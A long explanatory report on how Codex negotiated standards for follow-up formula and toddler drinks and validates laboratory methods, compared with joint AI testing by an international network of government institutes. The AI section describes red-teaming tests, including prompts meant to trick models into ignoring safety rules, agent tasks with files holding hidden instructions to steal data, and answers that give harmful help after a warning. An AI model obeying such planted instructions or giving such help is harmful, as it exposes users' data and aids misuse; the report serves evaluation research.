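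The Codex Alimentarius Commission's *Standard for Follow-up Formula* (1987) set one set of rules for formula for children aged six months to three years. New Zealand proposed a review in a discussion paper because national standards were diverging and the science had advanced. The Codex committee eventually wrote separate rules for formula for babies aged six to 12 months and drinks for toddlers aged one to three years.

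Cross-promotion caused the most argument. Kenya and Tanzania said that similar labels had led parents to give babies the wrong product. The charity Helen Keller International described a common numbering system, with a 1 on infant formula, a 2 on follow-up formula and a 3 on the toddler drink. The United States objected that Codex had no definition of cross-promotion and that the term could create needless barriers to trade. The EU, Argentina, New Zealand and ISDI said that a ban would make the standard too prescriptive.

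For a time the draft banned cross-promotion. In 2019 the Codex committee on food labelling agreed that the term had no clear definition, and Australia proposed other wording. Eleven delegations then stopped supporting the ban, including Burkina Faso and Mali, which had both described cross-promotion as a commercial strategy. The final text doesn't use the term. It requires formula for babies aged six to 12 months to have labels that parents can clearly tell apart from those of other formulas, and it forbids those labels from referring to the other products, including through numbers or images.

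IBFAN had wanted the standard to ban labels that merely resemble another product's. Companies and exporting countries kept that wording out, but they accepted a rule against the numbering system that Helen Keller International had described. FSANZ's *P1066 Supporting Document 2* (2026) proposes to ban stage numbers on toddler drinks in Australia and New Zealand. At Codex, delegates from both countries had resisted a ban on cross-promotion. They may therefore have objected partly to the term "cross-promotion" rather than to every restriction it implied.

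### Sugar, sweetness and flavourings

A WHO representative told the committee in 2016 that toddlers who drank 300 to 500 millilitres of these products a day would get 20% to 33% of their energy from them. The old standard set no upper limit on added sugar. Several governments wanted a strict limit, while the United States argued that plant-based drinks tend to taste bitter and that it knew of no scientific reason to exclude ordinary sugar.

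The Codex Alimentarius Commission's *Standard for Follow-up Formula for Older Infants and Product for Young Children* (2023) limits sugars other than lactose, the natural sugar in milk, in toddler drinks to 2.5 grams per 100 kilocalories, or about 10% of the drink's energy. National authorities may halve the limit. Under the standard, companies should not add sucrose or fructose, and they must not add any ingredient to make the drink taste sweeter.

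Limiting sweetness in drinks based on soy and other plants was harder. Under the draft, manufacturers should prefer carbohydrates with no sweet taste and never use one sweeter than lactose. In 2019 the committee asked Codex's specialists in laboratory methods whether anyone could measure sweetness, according to the law firm Keller and Heckman. They replied that no validated method existed. Baby Milk Action's *Baby food industry lobbies to weaken Codex standards on sweetness and flavouring* (2021) reports that New Zealand, Australia, the United States and ISDI then called for deleting the sentence, while the EU, Brazil, Norway and WHO were among its defenders.

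Members kept the sentence when they adopted the standard, although the United States repeated its objection. The United States had a valid point about measurement, because Codex had set a threshold without an agreed test. Two regulators could apply the same rule to the same drink and disagree about whether it complied.

The committee compromised on flavourings. Almost every government opposed them for babies under 12 months, and the standard bans them for that age group. The United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand wanted to allow them for toddlers. Industry groups and a European society of children's doctors argued that a ban would put toddler drinks covered by the standard at a disadvantage to less healthy drinks outside it. The EU saw no technical need for flavourings, and WHO and many developing countries also opposed them. The final text permits fruit extracts and vanilla flavourings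 for toddlers but lets any country restrict or prohibit them.

### A dispute among companies over protein

The old standard required 3.0 to 5.5 grams of protein per 100 kilocalories, more than newer research supported. ISDI proposed a minimum of 1.65 grams. Dairy producers, who sell milk protein, wanted higher levels. The International Dairy Federation also supported a limit on added sugar, provided that it excluded lactose. Such a limit was good for both children's teeth and milk sales, so industry positions did not always conflict with public health.

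The committee set the minimum at 1.8 grams and the maximum for babies at 3.0 grams. It allowed some formulas to contain as little as 1.6 grams, but only after a national or regional authority had assessed clinical evidence. ISDI had wanted to replace "clinically evaluated" with "scientifically substantiated", which could have let companies rely on weaker studies. Vietnam and Malaysia supported the change, one of the clearer cases of governments taking up an industry association's wording, but the final text still requires clinical evidence.

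### The reference to WHO's marketing code

By the end of 2021 the committee had settled everything except the preamble, according to the University of Reading (2021). The main question was whether the standard should mention WHO's marketing code. In earlier debates the EU, France and the United States had pointed out that the World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, had "welcomed with appreciation" the 2016 guidance on promotion but not approved it. The United States also argued that WHO policy documents lay outside Codex's mandate.

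USDA's *Report of the United States Delegate on the 43rd Session* (2023) describes the final negotiation, in March 2023. The American delegation argued that the standard needed no preamble, then supported one that said only that the standard had two parts. It later offered to accept a statement that the committee had considered WHO's policies. It opposed a paragraph telling countries to take the marketing code into account, because someone might read it as inconsistent with trade obligations. The committee adopted all three paragraphs, and nine countries, including the United States, entered reservations.

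The full commission adopted the standard unanimously in November 2023. The report of the Codex Alimentarius Commission (2023) records reservations from six members. The EU, Norway and Switzerland thought the limit for vitamin A in toddler drinks was too high to be safe, and the United States, Panama and Costa Rica objected to the preamble.

Campaigners had mixed reactions to the standard. In March, Baby Milk Action's *After 10 years of struggle, Codex puts child health before trade* (2023) celebrated the result. In December, IBFAN's *Codex green-lights wasteful, sweetened, Ultra-Processed drinks for older babies* (2023) criticised the standard for legitimising products that children do not need, though it added that the preamble would let governments restrict marketing without fear of WTO challenges. That overstates the effect of the preamble, which says that countries "should" take the marketing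 code into account, in line with their national context. A government could cite this in a trade dispute but would still have to defend its law under WTO rules.

The standard is already affecting national law. The Philippine FDA has drafted a circular to adopt it as a technical regulation, and FSANZ's *P1066 Supporting Document 1* (2026) considers whether to align Australian and New Zealand ingredient rules with the standard.

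### What a head count can prove

The counts show that companies had many chances to influence the committee and that health groups had few, but not that companies changed the text. A somewhat better test is to compare the positions of delegations with and without industry members. Boatwright and colleagues list both for the labelling dispute. The totals below are based on their lists and exclude Nepal and Tanzania, for which they mention only civil society members.

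| Delegation | Argued for stricter marketing rules | Argued for looser ones |
|---|---|---|
| No industry delegate | 12 | 8 |
| At least one industry delegate | 6 | 15 |

Of the delegations with an industry member, 71% took the commercial side, compared with 40% of the others. Companies may have swayed their governments, but the gap could also arise because countries that export milk powder have their own reasons to oppose marketing limits and are more likely to bring dairy companies along. New Zealand, for example, might well have taken the same position with a delegation of officials alone. The classification is also rough, since it puts China on the commercial side although China had supported a reference to WHO's guidance.

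Countries' positions did not always match the makeup of their delegations. Kenya spoke against cross-promotion in 2017 even though its delegation included industry representatives. Burkina Faso and Mali dropped their support for the ban in 2019, although government ministries represented them. Boatwright and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell who persuaded those two countries.

Companies can reply that the committee needs their knowledge. The standard allows a high level of vitamin C partly because liquid formula can lose a lot of it in storage, and manufacturers are likely to know more about such losses than a health ministry. That is a good reason to hear from companies, but not to let them outnumber health officials in national delegations. Companies can also say that only governments vote. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because under consensus, persuading a few delegations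 to speak up or stay silent can matter as much as winning a vote.

None of this meets Carpenter and Moss's test for capture. The new standard is stricter than the old one on sugar, and companies lost several of the arguments they cared about. They may still have prevented a stricter text, most plausibly on cross-promotion, but showing that would require letters or drafts from inside the delegations. The official record is little help because the 2023 report attributes some remarks only to "a Member" or "one Observer", and IBFAN says the United States had part of IBFAN's criticism removed from the report.

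### Conflicts of interest and the trust fund

FAO and WHO require the scientists on their expert panels to declare financial interests. National delegates, however, may work for a company with a stake in the outcome, because each government decides whom to send. IBFAN wants governments to stop including businesses in their delegations, or at least to stop letting them speak for the country. It also wants industry associations to use names that reveal whom they represent. Boatwright and colleagues found it unclear how Codex judges whether experts outside its official panels are independent.

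The existing safeguards have had little visible effect on industry attendance. The number of industry representatives in national delegations rose from 55 in 2015 to 71 in 2019, and their share stayed about the same. Codex has never excluded company delegates, so nobody can compare its standards with those it would have produced without them.

Poorer countries have trouble getting to the meetings at all. IATP's *Comments Submitted to the Independent Evaluation of the Codex Alimentarius*, written before Codex had a working travel fund, said that fewer than a quarter of members took part in most committee meetings. FAO and WHO launched the Codex Trust Fund in 2004 to help developing countries take part. Over its first 12 years, the fund sought $40 million and received $18 million from 15 governments. A successor began in 2016.

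On average, 68 of the 189 members attended the nutrition committee between 2015 and 2019. Over those five years, high-income countries sent 489 delegates and low-income countries sent 40. The number of low-income countries attending rose from four to six, too small a change to credit to the fund. Overall attendance has since fallen, to 60 countries in 2023 and 51 in 2024, according to USDA's *Report of the United States Delegate on the 44th Session* (2024).

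Travel funding can get a delegate from a low-income country to the negotiations, but that delegate may face a team of specialists from a rich country. The low-income countries that did attend helped keep cross-promotion on the agenda for several years. Yet Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger were among the delegations that stopped seeking a ban on it in 2019, so attendance alone was not enough to secure the wording they had wanted.

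## How Codex makes laboratory results comparable

Under the Codex Alimentarius Commission's *Comprehensive guidance for the process of submission, consideration and endorsement of methods*, every requirement in a food standard needs a laboratory method that countries can use in a dispute. A specialist committee on methods of analysis and sampling reviews those methods. Codex normally tries to avoid setting requirements without a validated method, but it did so when it restricted the sweetness of toddler drinks.

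Two competent laboratories can get different results for the same food. Mould toxins are often concentrated in a few kernels, so two scoops from one sack of nuts can differ widely. Even with a perfectly mixed sample, one laboratory may extract more of a contaminant than the other or calibrate its instrument slightly differently, and every weighing adds a small random error.

Repeatability is how closely results agree when one laboratory repeats a test on the same material, with the same method and equipment, over a short time. Reproducibility is how closely they agree when different laboratories apply the same method to the same material. In *The ‘Horwitz ratio’*, Thompson and Wood examined food trials reported between 1990 and 2000. Results typically varied about twice as much between laboratories as within one, and by a much larger factor for some foods and methods. Getting the same answer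 twice in one laboratory is therefore only weak evidence that another laboratory would get it too.

### When the method defines the result

The committee sorts methods into four types.

| Type | Role | How many Codex lists for one measurement | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| I, defining | The result has no meaning apart from the method | One, with no Type II or III beside it | Weight lost on drying |
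| II, reference | Settles disputes and calibrates other methods | One | Measuring halide salts by voltage |
| III, approved alternative | Routine inspection and control | Several | Two classic titrations for chloride |
| IV, tentative | Traditional or new, without enough validation data | Several | Estimating synthetic colours |

What counts as "moisture" in a food powder depends on how a chemist measures it, whereas lead is present in a juice whichever method is used. Whey powder, for example, contains lactose crystals that hold water in their structure. GEA's *Water of Crystallization* (2024), a method sheet from a maker of drying equipment, describes two ways to measure the powder's water. Six hours in an oven at 87°C drives off only the free water, while a chemical titration also measures the water in the crystals.

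The water bound in the crystals makes up about 5% of the weight of crystalline lactose. A powder that is 60% crystalline lactose, with 2% free water, would therefore have 2% moisture by the oven method and 5% by titration. If the limit were 4%, the powder would pass in a laboratory that used the oven and fail in one that used titration, even if both did the test correctly.

A Type I method removes this ambiguity by defining the quantity as the result of one procedure. But every laboratory then needs the same equipment, and nobody can switch to a cheaper or better procedure without changing what the limit means. In March 2026 the committee considered two methods for measuring moisture in omega-3 oil made from microbes, one at 103°C and one at 130°C. According to Leprêtre, it asked the Codex committee on fats and oils either to set a separate limit for each temperature or to pick one method.

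A defining method can also be easy to cheat. Laboratories usually estimate protein by measuring nitrogen and multiplying by a fixed factor, often 6.25. Melamine, an industrial chemical, is about two-thirds nitrogen by weight, so each gram counts as roughly four grams of protein. Laboratories testing food that contains melamine can therefore agree with each other and all overstate its protein content. In the 2008 scandal, producers used melamine to raise the apparent protein in infant formula, and Callaghan Innovation, a New Zealand government agency, attributes the deaths of six infants to it.

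### Letting laboratories choose the method

When a test measures a specific chemical, Codex can state how well a method must perform and accept any method that meets the criteria. The Codex Alimentarius Commission's *Procedural Manual* gives the example of lead in fruit juice, which has a limit of 0.05 milligrams per kilogram. A suitable method must work at levels down to about 0.03 milligrams per kilogram, and the standard deviation of results from different laboratories must be no more than 44% of their average.

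Only three of the eight methods in the example qualify. One cannot detect such low levels of lead, and another had a spread of 106% at the lowest level tested. Two more fail because their instructions cover only fats or only water. A method for sugars qualifies even though its description does not mention juice, because juice contains a lot of sugar. The manual concludes that numerical criteria alone cannot settle whether a method is suitable, so specialists can still disagree.

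The committee prefers criteria where possible. National Law Review's *CODEX ALIMENTARIUS* (2025) reports that the committee asked the nutrition committee to consider criteria for follow-up formula because they let countries choose their own methods. Laboratories can keep the instruments they own and adopt new techniques without another negotiation. Criteria also make it harder for one company's product to become the compulsory test. Under existing Codex rules, the committee should not endorse a proprietary method if an equally good open one is available.

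This freedom makes results less comparable. If laboratories' results had the full 44% spread, about a third of the laboratories testing a juice with 0.05 milligrams of lead per kilogram would report less than 0.028 or more than 0.072 milligrams. Two methods that both meet the criteria may also err in opposite directions. Codex expects approved alternative methods to lead to the same decision about a food, and keeps a Type II method for cases where they don't.

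Performance criteria cannot replace a Type I method, because there is no independent quantity to judge a substitute against. They are also awkward when a limit applies to the sum of several substances. For example, Codex limits total aflatoxins, a group of related mould toxins, in some spices and nuts. In March 2026 the committee dropped the performance criteria for the total but kept criteria for each toxin. The limit on the total stayed in place.

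### Collaborative studies

The figures for spread come from collaborative studies, in which many laboratories test the same materials. These studies take a lot of work, so the protocol from IUPAC, the international chemistry union, requires developers to test a method thoroughly in one laboratory first. The organiser then prepares uniform samples at several concentrations. *Validation protocol of analytical methods*, from the international wine organisation OIV, sets a minimum of five materials, or three if the method will only be used to check one limit in one product.

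Each laboratory receives coded samples, including hidden duplicates, and follows a fixed protocol. The organiser estimates repeatability from the differences between duplicates and reproducibility from the differences between laboratories. Ten to 20 laboratories usually take part. The International Dairy Federation (2023) used 14 laboratories in eight countries for a study of moisture in dried milk products.

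Outliers can greatly change the measured spread between laboratories. Suppose nine laboratories average 10 units with a standard deviation of 0.5, and a tenth reports 20. The relative spread is 5% without the tenth result and 29% with it. If the tenth laboratory misread the protocol, its result is a poor guide to the method. But if competent people often misread the protocol, the protocol itself is flawed, and removing every outlier would hide that. Organisers therefore use statistical tests to decide which results to exclude, and readers need to know how many they removed.

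### The Horwitz formula

A study might find a spread of 20%, which would be terrible for the sugar in a syrup and quite good for a trace of pesticide. William Horwitz, a chemist at the FDA, compared the results of a very large number of collaborative studies and found that the spread depended mostly on concentration. His formula for the expected relative standard deviation between laboratories is

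2^(1 − 0.5·log10 C) percent,

where C is the substance's share of the sample by mass. At one part per million, C is 10^−6 and its logarithm is −6. The exponent is then 1 + 3 = 4, so the expected spread is 16%. At one part per billion the exponent is 1 + 4.5 = 5.5, which gives about 45%. The spread doubles each time the concentration falls a hundredfold.

The Royal Society of Chemistry's *The amazing Horwitz function* (2004) reports that the pattern held across very different substances and instruments, that studies from the 1920s fell on the same curve as those from the 1990s, and that nobody had found an accepted explanation.

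Chemists judge a method by dividing the observed spread in laboratories' results by the expected spread. At one part per million, the expected spread is 16%, so an observed spread of 24% gives a ratio of 1.5. Codex accepts ratios up to 2, and IUPAC's *Horwitz ratio* gives 0.5 to 2 as acceptable in practice. A very low ratio may mean that the method is excellent, or that laboratories consulted each other or left out awkward results.

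The formula fits less well at extreme concentrations. Below about ten parts per billion, the observed spread levels off at 20–25% instead of continuing to rise. According to the Royal Society of Chemistry, this is because a method with more spread would hardly give useful numbers. Codex therefore uses a flat 22% for concentrations below 0.1 milligrams per kilogram. At one part per billion, this roughly doubles the ratio for a method with a 40% spread, from about 0.9 by Horwitz's formula to 1.8.

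The ratio is also imprecise, because a typical study includes so few laboratories that the estimated spread can easily be off by 30%, enough to move a method across the cutoff. *The Characteristic Function, a Method-Specific Alternative to the Horwitz Function* proposes a separate curve for each method, partly because Horwitz's formula doesn't account for a detection limit. The formula describes the precision laboratories have achieved in the past, so a good ratio doesn't show that a method is precise enough to protect consumers or that its results are correct.

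### Checking laboratories and settling disputes

A collaborative study tests a method, while proficiency testing checks laboratories. An organiser sends every laboratory the same material, and each usually analyses it by its normal method. A laboratory's score is the difference between its result and the accepted value, divided by a standard deviation that the organiser considers reasonable. Some organisers calculate that standard deviation with Horwitz's formula. If the accepted value is 1 milligram per kilogram, the formula gives 0.16, so a laboratory that reports 1.4 scores 2.5. Organisers commonly treat a score beyond 2 as a warning and one beyond 3 as a failure.

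These schemes give a rough idea of how much more results vary when laboratories choose their own methods. Early data from FAPAS, a British food scheme, followed a curve that gives a spread of about 25% at one part per million, compared with Horwitz's 16%. Other differences between the two sets of data could explain part of the gap. Free choice of method does not work at all for a quantity such as moisture. A New Zealand dairy scheme described by EPTIS, a database of proficiency tests, lists oven moisture at 102°C separately from moisture by a reference dryer.

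Accreditation adds an outside inspection of a laboratory's staff, equipment and records, usually against the international standard ISO/IEC 17025. Codex relies on accreditation most when only one laboratory has validated a method, and then requires the method's users to work under that standard or under Good Laboratory Practice, the rules behind the OECD's chemicals decision. Accreditation is evidence that a laboratory can do the work properly, but it can't guarantee that a particular result is correct.

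Countries can make different decisions even when they agree on the reading. Suppose the limit for a contaminant is 0.05 and the laboratory finds 0.055, with an uncertainty of 0.01. A country that subtracts the uncertainty before comparing the result with the limit will accept the food, and one that doesn't will reject it. Now suppose the reading is 0.045, but the method recovers only 80% of the contaminant. A country that corrects for this gets 0.056 and rejects food that a country using the uncorrected reading would accept.

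The Procedural Manual treats these differences as administrative rather than scientific, and recommends that each standard specify how to handle them. Codex also has guidelines for settling disputes over test results. The committee sent them for final adoption in March 2009, according to the University of Reading's *Food Law News* (2009).

### Why methods cause fewer fights than limits

The committee on methods rarely splits as Codex did over ractopamine. In May 2025 it agreed on every item on its agenda, according to the Codex Alimentarius Commission's *Virtual session closes with agreement on a range of methods and plans* (2025). One reason is that members can settle many of their disagreements with a collaborative study, whereas no experiment can show how much risk the public should accept. Criteria and approved alternatives also let two countries keep different methods, so they don't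 have to fight over whose test to use.

The people who attend the committee's meetings probably matter too. In the Codex Alimentarius Commission's *A guarantee that the best regulations can be developed*, the committee's chair, Attila Nagy, describes meetings of 170 to 180 experts from more than 40 countries and 15 standards bodies. Many know each other from years of working groups. When they can't agree, they often leave the choice to governments. For example, the committee endorsed a dietary fibre method that also measures some substances outside Codex's definition of fibre, with a note that authorities should subtract them "where deemed appropriate".

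The committee's record makes agreement on methods look somewhat easier than it is, because its main list excludes methods for pesticides and animal drugs, two of the most contested subjects in food trade. Countries also argue over a method's official status. Peru and several other Latin American countries wanted Codex to upgrade its tentative method for protein in quinoa to Type I. The committee refused in 2025 and 2026, partly because a better method might soon be available and a Type I listing would make the current one harder to replace. Peru entered a reservation both times.

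Sampling can be just as contentious, because it determines who bears the risk of error. In March 2026 New Zealand objected to the sampling plans for several Asian food standards because the plans were designed to limit the chance of rejecting a good shipment rather than the chance of accepting a bad one. After a long argument between New Zealand and Japan, the committee endorsed the plans and forwarded the objections.

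### The honey that failed its purity test

Manuka honey, from New Zealand, shows how much can depend on a method. Fraudsters dilute honey with cane sugar or corn syrup, which contain more of a heavy form of carbon than sugar from most of the flowers bees visit. The standard test, AOAC 998.12, compares the carbon in the honey with the carbon in protein extracted from it. Syrup contains almost no protein, so adding it shifts the honey's carbon value but not the protein's. On the scale chemists use, cane and corn sugar measure about −10 parts per thousand and ordinary honey about −25. A gap of 1 part per thousand between a honey and its protein therefore suggests about 7% added sugar, the usual cutoff for adulteration.

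*Modified sugar adulteration test applied to New Zealand honey* (Frew, McComb and colleagues, 2013) reported that 37% of genuine manuka samples, taken directly from hives, failed the test. The NZ Herald reported that the United States and China routinely used the test, and that manuka made up most of New Zealand's honey exports, worth $101.6 million a year.

Rogers (2013) compared results from ten laboratories in several countries and found that they agreed to within about 0.2 parts per thousand for honey and 0.3 for protein, so poor laboratory work was not the main problem. Rogers also found that pollen and dust could contaminate the protein and distort its value, and proposed removing them by filtering or spinning. AOAC revised the method that year, but Frew and colleagues found that many manuka samples still failed the test even when the protein had been purified.

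Beekeepers sometimes feed their bees cane syrup, so honey taken from a hive may contain it. But Rogers, Grainger and Manley-Harris (2014), in *The Unique Manuka Effect*, found a chemical reaction that raises the apparent sugar content without any syrup. The reaction produces methylglyoxal, the compound for which buyers prize manuka honey, and it speeds up with heat and continues in storage. Grainger (2022), in *C4 sugar adulteration methodology*, notes that honey with more than 250 milligrams of methylglyoxal per kilogram often fails the C4 sugar test, which therefore penalised some of the most valuable honey.

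AOAC had adopted the test in 1998 to catch a common fraud, so importers probably did not choose it to keep manuka out. But New Zealand could not solve the problem by using a better test at home, because its exporters had to meet the requirements of the countries where they sold. *C4 Sugar AOAC and C4 Screening*, from the New Zealand testing company Hill Labs, offers honey producers a cheaper screening test but says they need the AOAC method for export.

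## Joint AI tests by the government network

Governments that test advanced AI models have not yet agreed on a method, whereas honey exporters know which test their product has to pass. These governments began comparing results only in late 2024.

In November of that year, nine countries and the European Union founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each takes part through a government office or testing body, such as the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* reports that members confirmed a new name and mandate in San Diego in December 2025. The new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, drops the word "safety".

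The Network has no authority to set binding rules. ICH members agree to apply ICH guidelines, and Codex standards influence trade disputes, but the Network produces only test reports and voluntary advice. Its members have published results from three joint exercises, which were mainly meant to improve their testing methods rather than to rank models.

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
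|---|---|---|---|
| Models tested | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Four main models, unnamed |
| Tasks | School maths, reading, general knowledge | Up to 699 prompts per language, most of them probing for harmful answers | 156 fraud and data-leak tasks per language; 119 hacking tasks |
| Languages | 14, in one test | 10 | 9, for fraud and leaks |
| Who ran the models | United States, UK, Singapore | Singapore, with separate runs by Australia and Japan | Singapore, France and South Korea (fraud and leaks); UK, EU and Australia (hacking) |
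| Scoring | Comparison with known answers | People and one AI judge | People and two AI judges (fraud and leaks); success rate (hacking) |

### One maths test in three laboratories

In the 2024 pilot, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same model on GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems, and SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the passage. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) lists the scores as percentages.

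| Laboratory | Maths | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, later corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 |
| UK | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4 | 82.7 |

On the maths test, all three laboratories showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The American and Singaporean laboratories used the same examples, but Singapore's first score was 6.5 points below the American one, far more than the American margin of error of half a point.

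The teams exchanged code and logs, and traced the differences to how much text the model was allowed to write and how the software extracted the final answer from it. A model that solves a problem but runs out of space before stating the answer gets no credit. After Singapore corrected its setup, the share of wrong answers fell from 10.1% to 3.8%, so more than half of the original errors seem to have come from the test rather than the model.

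The laboratories deliberately ran the reading test differently. The Americans asked the model to reason step by step and spent time refining their instructions, while the other two laboratories gave it basic instructions. The American score was 9.4 points higher than the British one, and neither score was a mistake. In Codex's terms, a benchmark score is more like the moisture in a food powder than the lead in a juice, because it means little apart from the procedure that produced it.

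The pilot resembled a collaborative study in food chemistry, but with far fewer laboratories and a looser protocol. Three laboratories can show that a problem exists but are too few to estimate its size reliably.

### Harmful requests in ten languages

The February 2025 exercise tested whether a model that refuses harmful requests in English also refuses them in other languages. Members translated more than 6,000 prompts covering privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to trick the model into ignoring its safety rules (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*). Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages. Australia repeated them in Mandarin and Japan in Japanese, to check whether a different computing setup changed the results.

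Speakers of each language then marked every answer as acceptable or unacceptable. On average, they accepted 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's. Results were slightly worse in most other languages than in English, but on privacy, the English results were worse than those in the best other language, by about 8 points for one model and 14 for the other.

An AI judge, a language model that scores another model's answers, also scored the same answers. It disagreed with the human markers on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, including 18.9% in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. Most often, they disagreed because the judge accepted an answer that opened with a warning but then gave harmful help. In one case, a user had a lock of hair from a named man and asked about running a DNA test on it. The model explained what the test would need and advised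 consulting a lawyer. The judge accepted this answer, but the human marker did not.

The human markers were not a perfect reference either. Most languages had only a few, and some changed their minds when they reread a prompt. The right answer also depended on national law. The Canadian team, which marked the Cantonese answers, found that a prompt about misusing T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer tested anything in Canada because the copyright had expired there in 2016. Two countries could therefore use all the same test items and still disagree about which answers should pass.

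### Agents, fraud and hacking

In July 2025 the Network tested AI agents, which plan, use tools such as a web browser, and carry out tasks in several steps. The United States did not take part, but the hacking tests used software written by its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards institute NIST.

*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes both halves of the exercise. For the tests on fraud and data leaks, Singapore gave two agents simulated tools and three kinds of task. Some were openly harmful requests, such as finding a fake passport. Some were innocent requests that led the agent to a file containing hidden instructions to steal data. Others were vague enough to cause an accident, such as a request to email a document to someone who had the same name as another contact.

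One agent passed about 46% of its tasks on average and the other about 23%, and the rates varied widely by language. These figures make the agents look more dangerous than they were, because an agent could also fail by being unable to finish a harmless task. In English, this happened in about 30% of the harmless tasks. A regulator would want to know how much of a low score came from incompetence, since a more capable agent might score higher on the harmless tasks but also cause more damage when given a harmful one.

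The AI judges were less reliable here than they had been on single answers. One disagreed with people on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* gives averages of about 23% and 28%. People passed about 35% of the runs, so a judge that failed every run would have disagreed with them about 35% of the time. Both AI judges did better than that, but not by much. They were usually too lenient. For example, some agents began a harmful task and then paused to ask a question. People counted this as a failure, but the AI judges sometimes passed it because the agent had not finished.

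For the hacking tests, British, European and Australian testers ran two other models on 40 professional-level exercises from the Cybench benchmark and 79 easier ones from Intercode. Each model got ten attempts per exercise. On Intercode, one model solved 45 of the 79 exercises on some attempts but not others, and the other did the same on 39. A laboratory that allowed only one attempt per exercise could therefore get quite a different list of solved exercises each time it ran the test.

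The testers also found that removing one of the agent's tools or rewording its instructions made no significant difference to performance. Raising the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, lowered one model's performance but not the other's. The participants' accounts differ on which model was affected. Seah and colleagues identify it as Model E, while UK AISI's summary names Model F. The agents also ran into faults in the test computers on 13% to 40% of the exercises they failed. Those exercises were still solvable, but the faults may have lowered the scores.

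### Who runs the models

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) records what each member did in the three exercises. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the scoring tools. Kenya translated and marked Kiswahili answers in early 2025 and wrote ten fraud tasks for the agents later that year. Adan and colleagues found no record that Kenya had run a model. They also found none for Canada, a wealthy country, so money doesn't fully explain the difference in roles. The documents don't show whether either country wanted a larger role.

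This matters if governments want to rely on each other's results, because a country that has never run the tests will struggle to tell a sound score from an unsound one like Singapore's original 89.9. OECD members rely on laboratory inspections to tell the difference, while the Network has so far focused on shared methods and better records.

Adan and colleagues, writing in November 2026, found no published joint exercise after July 2025. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) commits the two governments, both members of the network, to exploring coordinated evaluations and developing compatible security standards.

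### What members agree on

The Network moved from joint tests to written advice. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published in February 2026, lists eight points on which members agreed. Under these, evaluators should decide a test's purpose before running it, publish enough detail for others to repeat it, and state how uncertain the result is. They should check transcripts for faults, report each test separately, and write headline findings that policymakers can understand. They should also match test conditions to the test's purpose and consider other languages and cultures.

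These points are largely uncontroversial, so the five open questions are a better guide to where members differ. Members had not settled whether every test should rest on an account of how the model could cause harm, what to do first when money is short, or how to test a whole product rather than the model inside it. They also had not decided how much to keep secret or how much a standard report template should vary to fit different tests. A common format was one of ICH's most useful achievements, and the Network does not have one yet.

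NIST (2026) noted that the consensus reflected many of CAISI's own efforts and said CAISI would keep advocating for US interests in the Network. Both remarks fit the game in which two regulators each prefer their own test.

### The July 2026 guidance

Members of the Network (NAAIMES) completed their first guidance document in time for a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (NAAIMES, 2026) is for outside evaluators who run existing tests that software can score. It recommends that evaluators first write down the purpose of the test and define the ability it should measure. They should then check that the chosen benchmark measures that ability, reading some of the questions where possible.

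The guidance on comparability says evaluators should always score every model's answers by the same criteria. They may prompt models differently to find the best each can do, because a prompt that suits one model may suit another badly. Two laboratories could follow all of this advice and still differ by nine points, as in the pilot's reading test, but they would have records that explained the gap.

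The guidance covers elicitation in the most detail. If an evaluator adjusts a prompt until the score rises, the prompt may work better only on those questions. The guidance therefore recommends using a handful of a benchmark's questions for exploration, 70% to 80% for tuning the prompts, and the remaining 20% to 30% for the final score.

This protects against a common error but makes small tests imprecise. On a benchmark of 100 questions, about 25 would remain for the final score. If the model got half of them right, the 95% margin of error would be about 20 points either way. The percentages in the guidance are a rule of thumb, and large benchmarks can use a smaller tuning share.

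The advice on records addresses problems that arose in the joint exercises. Evaluators should keep the complete inputs and outputs, the judge's reasoning, the exact version of the model and the code, and every setting, including those they tried and dropped. They should also record which company's servers ran the model, since some providers run compressed versions that perform worse. Comparing results with published scores early on can reveal this.

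The Network's guidance builds on NIST AI 800-2, a CAISI draft on benchmark testing that NIST opened for comment until 31 March 2026. ExecutiveGov describes the draft as having three parts, which cover choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. The guidance takes its main design principles from the draft and follows the first two parts closely. It adds advice for outside evaluators but does not cover how to interpret results.

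It also excludes tests of agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, and studies of whether a model helps people do something dangerous. Evaluators still choose the benchmark, the number of attempts, the computing budget and what counts as a worrying score. In the terms of drug and food regulation, this is closer to a statement of good laboratory practice than to a test guideline, because it doesn't specify any particular test.

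UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the next guidance will focus particularly on agents. Three network members have written papers on the open questions. The French paper advises evaluators with little money to start with quick tests, and to ask which decision the result could change before paying for more testing.

### Tests that models outgrow

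A two-year rat study from the 1980s can still be informative because rats have hardly changed, but AI models improve so quickly that a test can become too easy soon after people start using it. Evaluators call a benchmark saturated when the best models all score so highly that it no longer distinguishes between them.

The Network's members acknowledged in 2024 that GSM8K and SQuAD2.0 were probably already saturated. At a score of 96%, halving a model's mistakes would add only two points. The British and American laboratories differed by 1.6 points on the same model, so the test could barely distinguish real progress from a difference between laboratories. This would be a problem for a regulator, though it was not one for a trial of methods.

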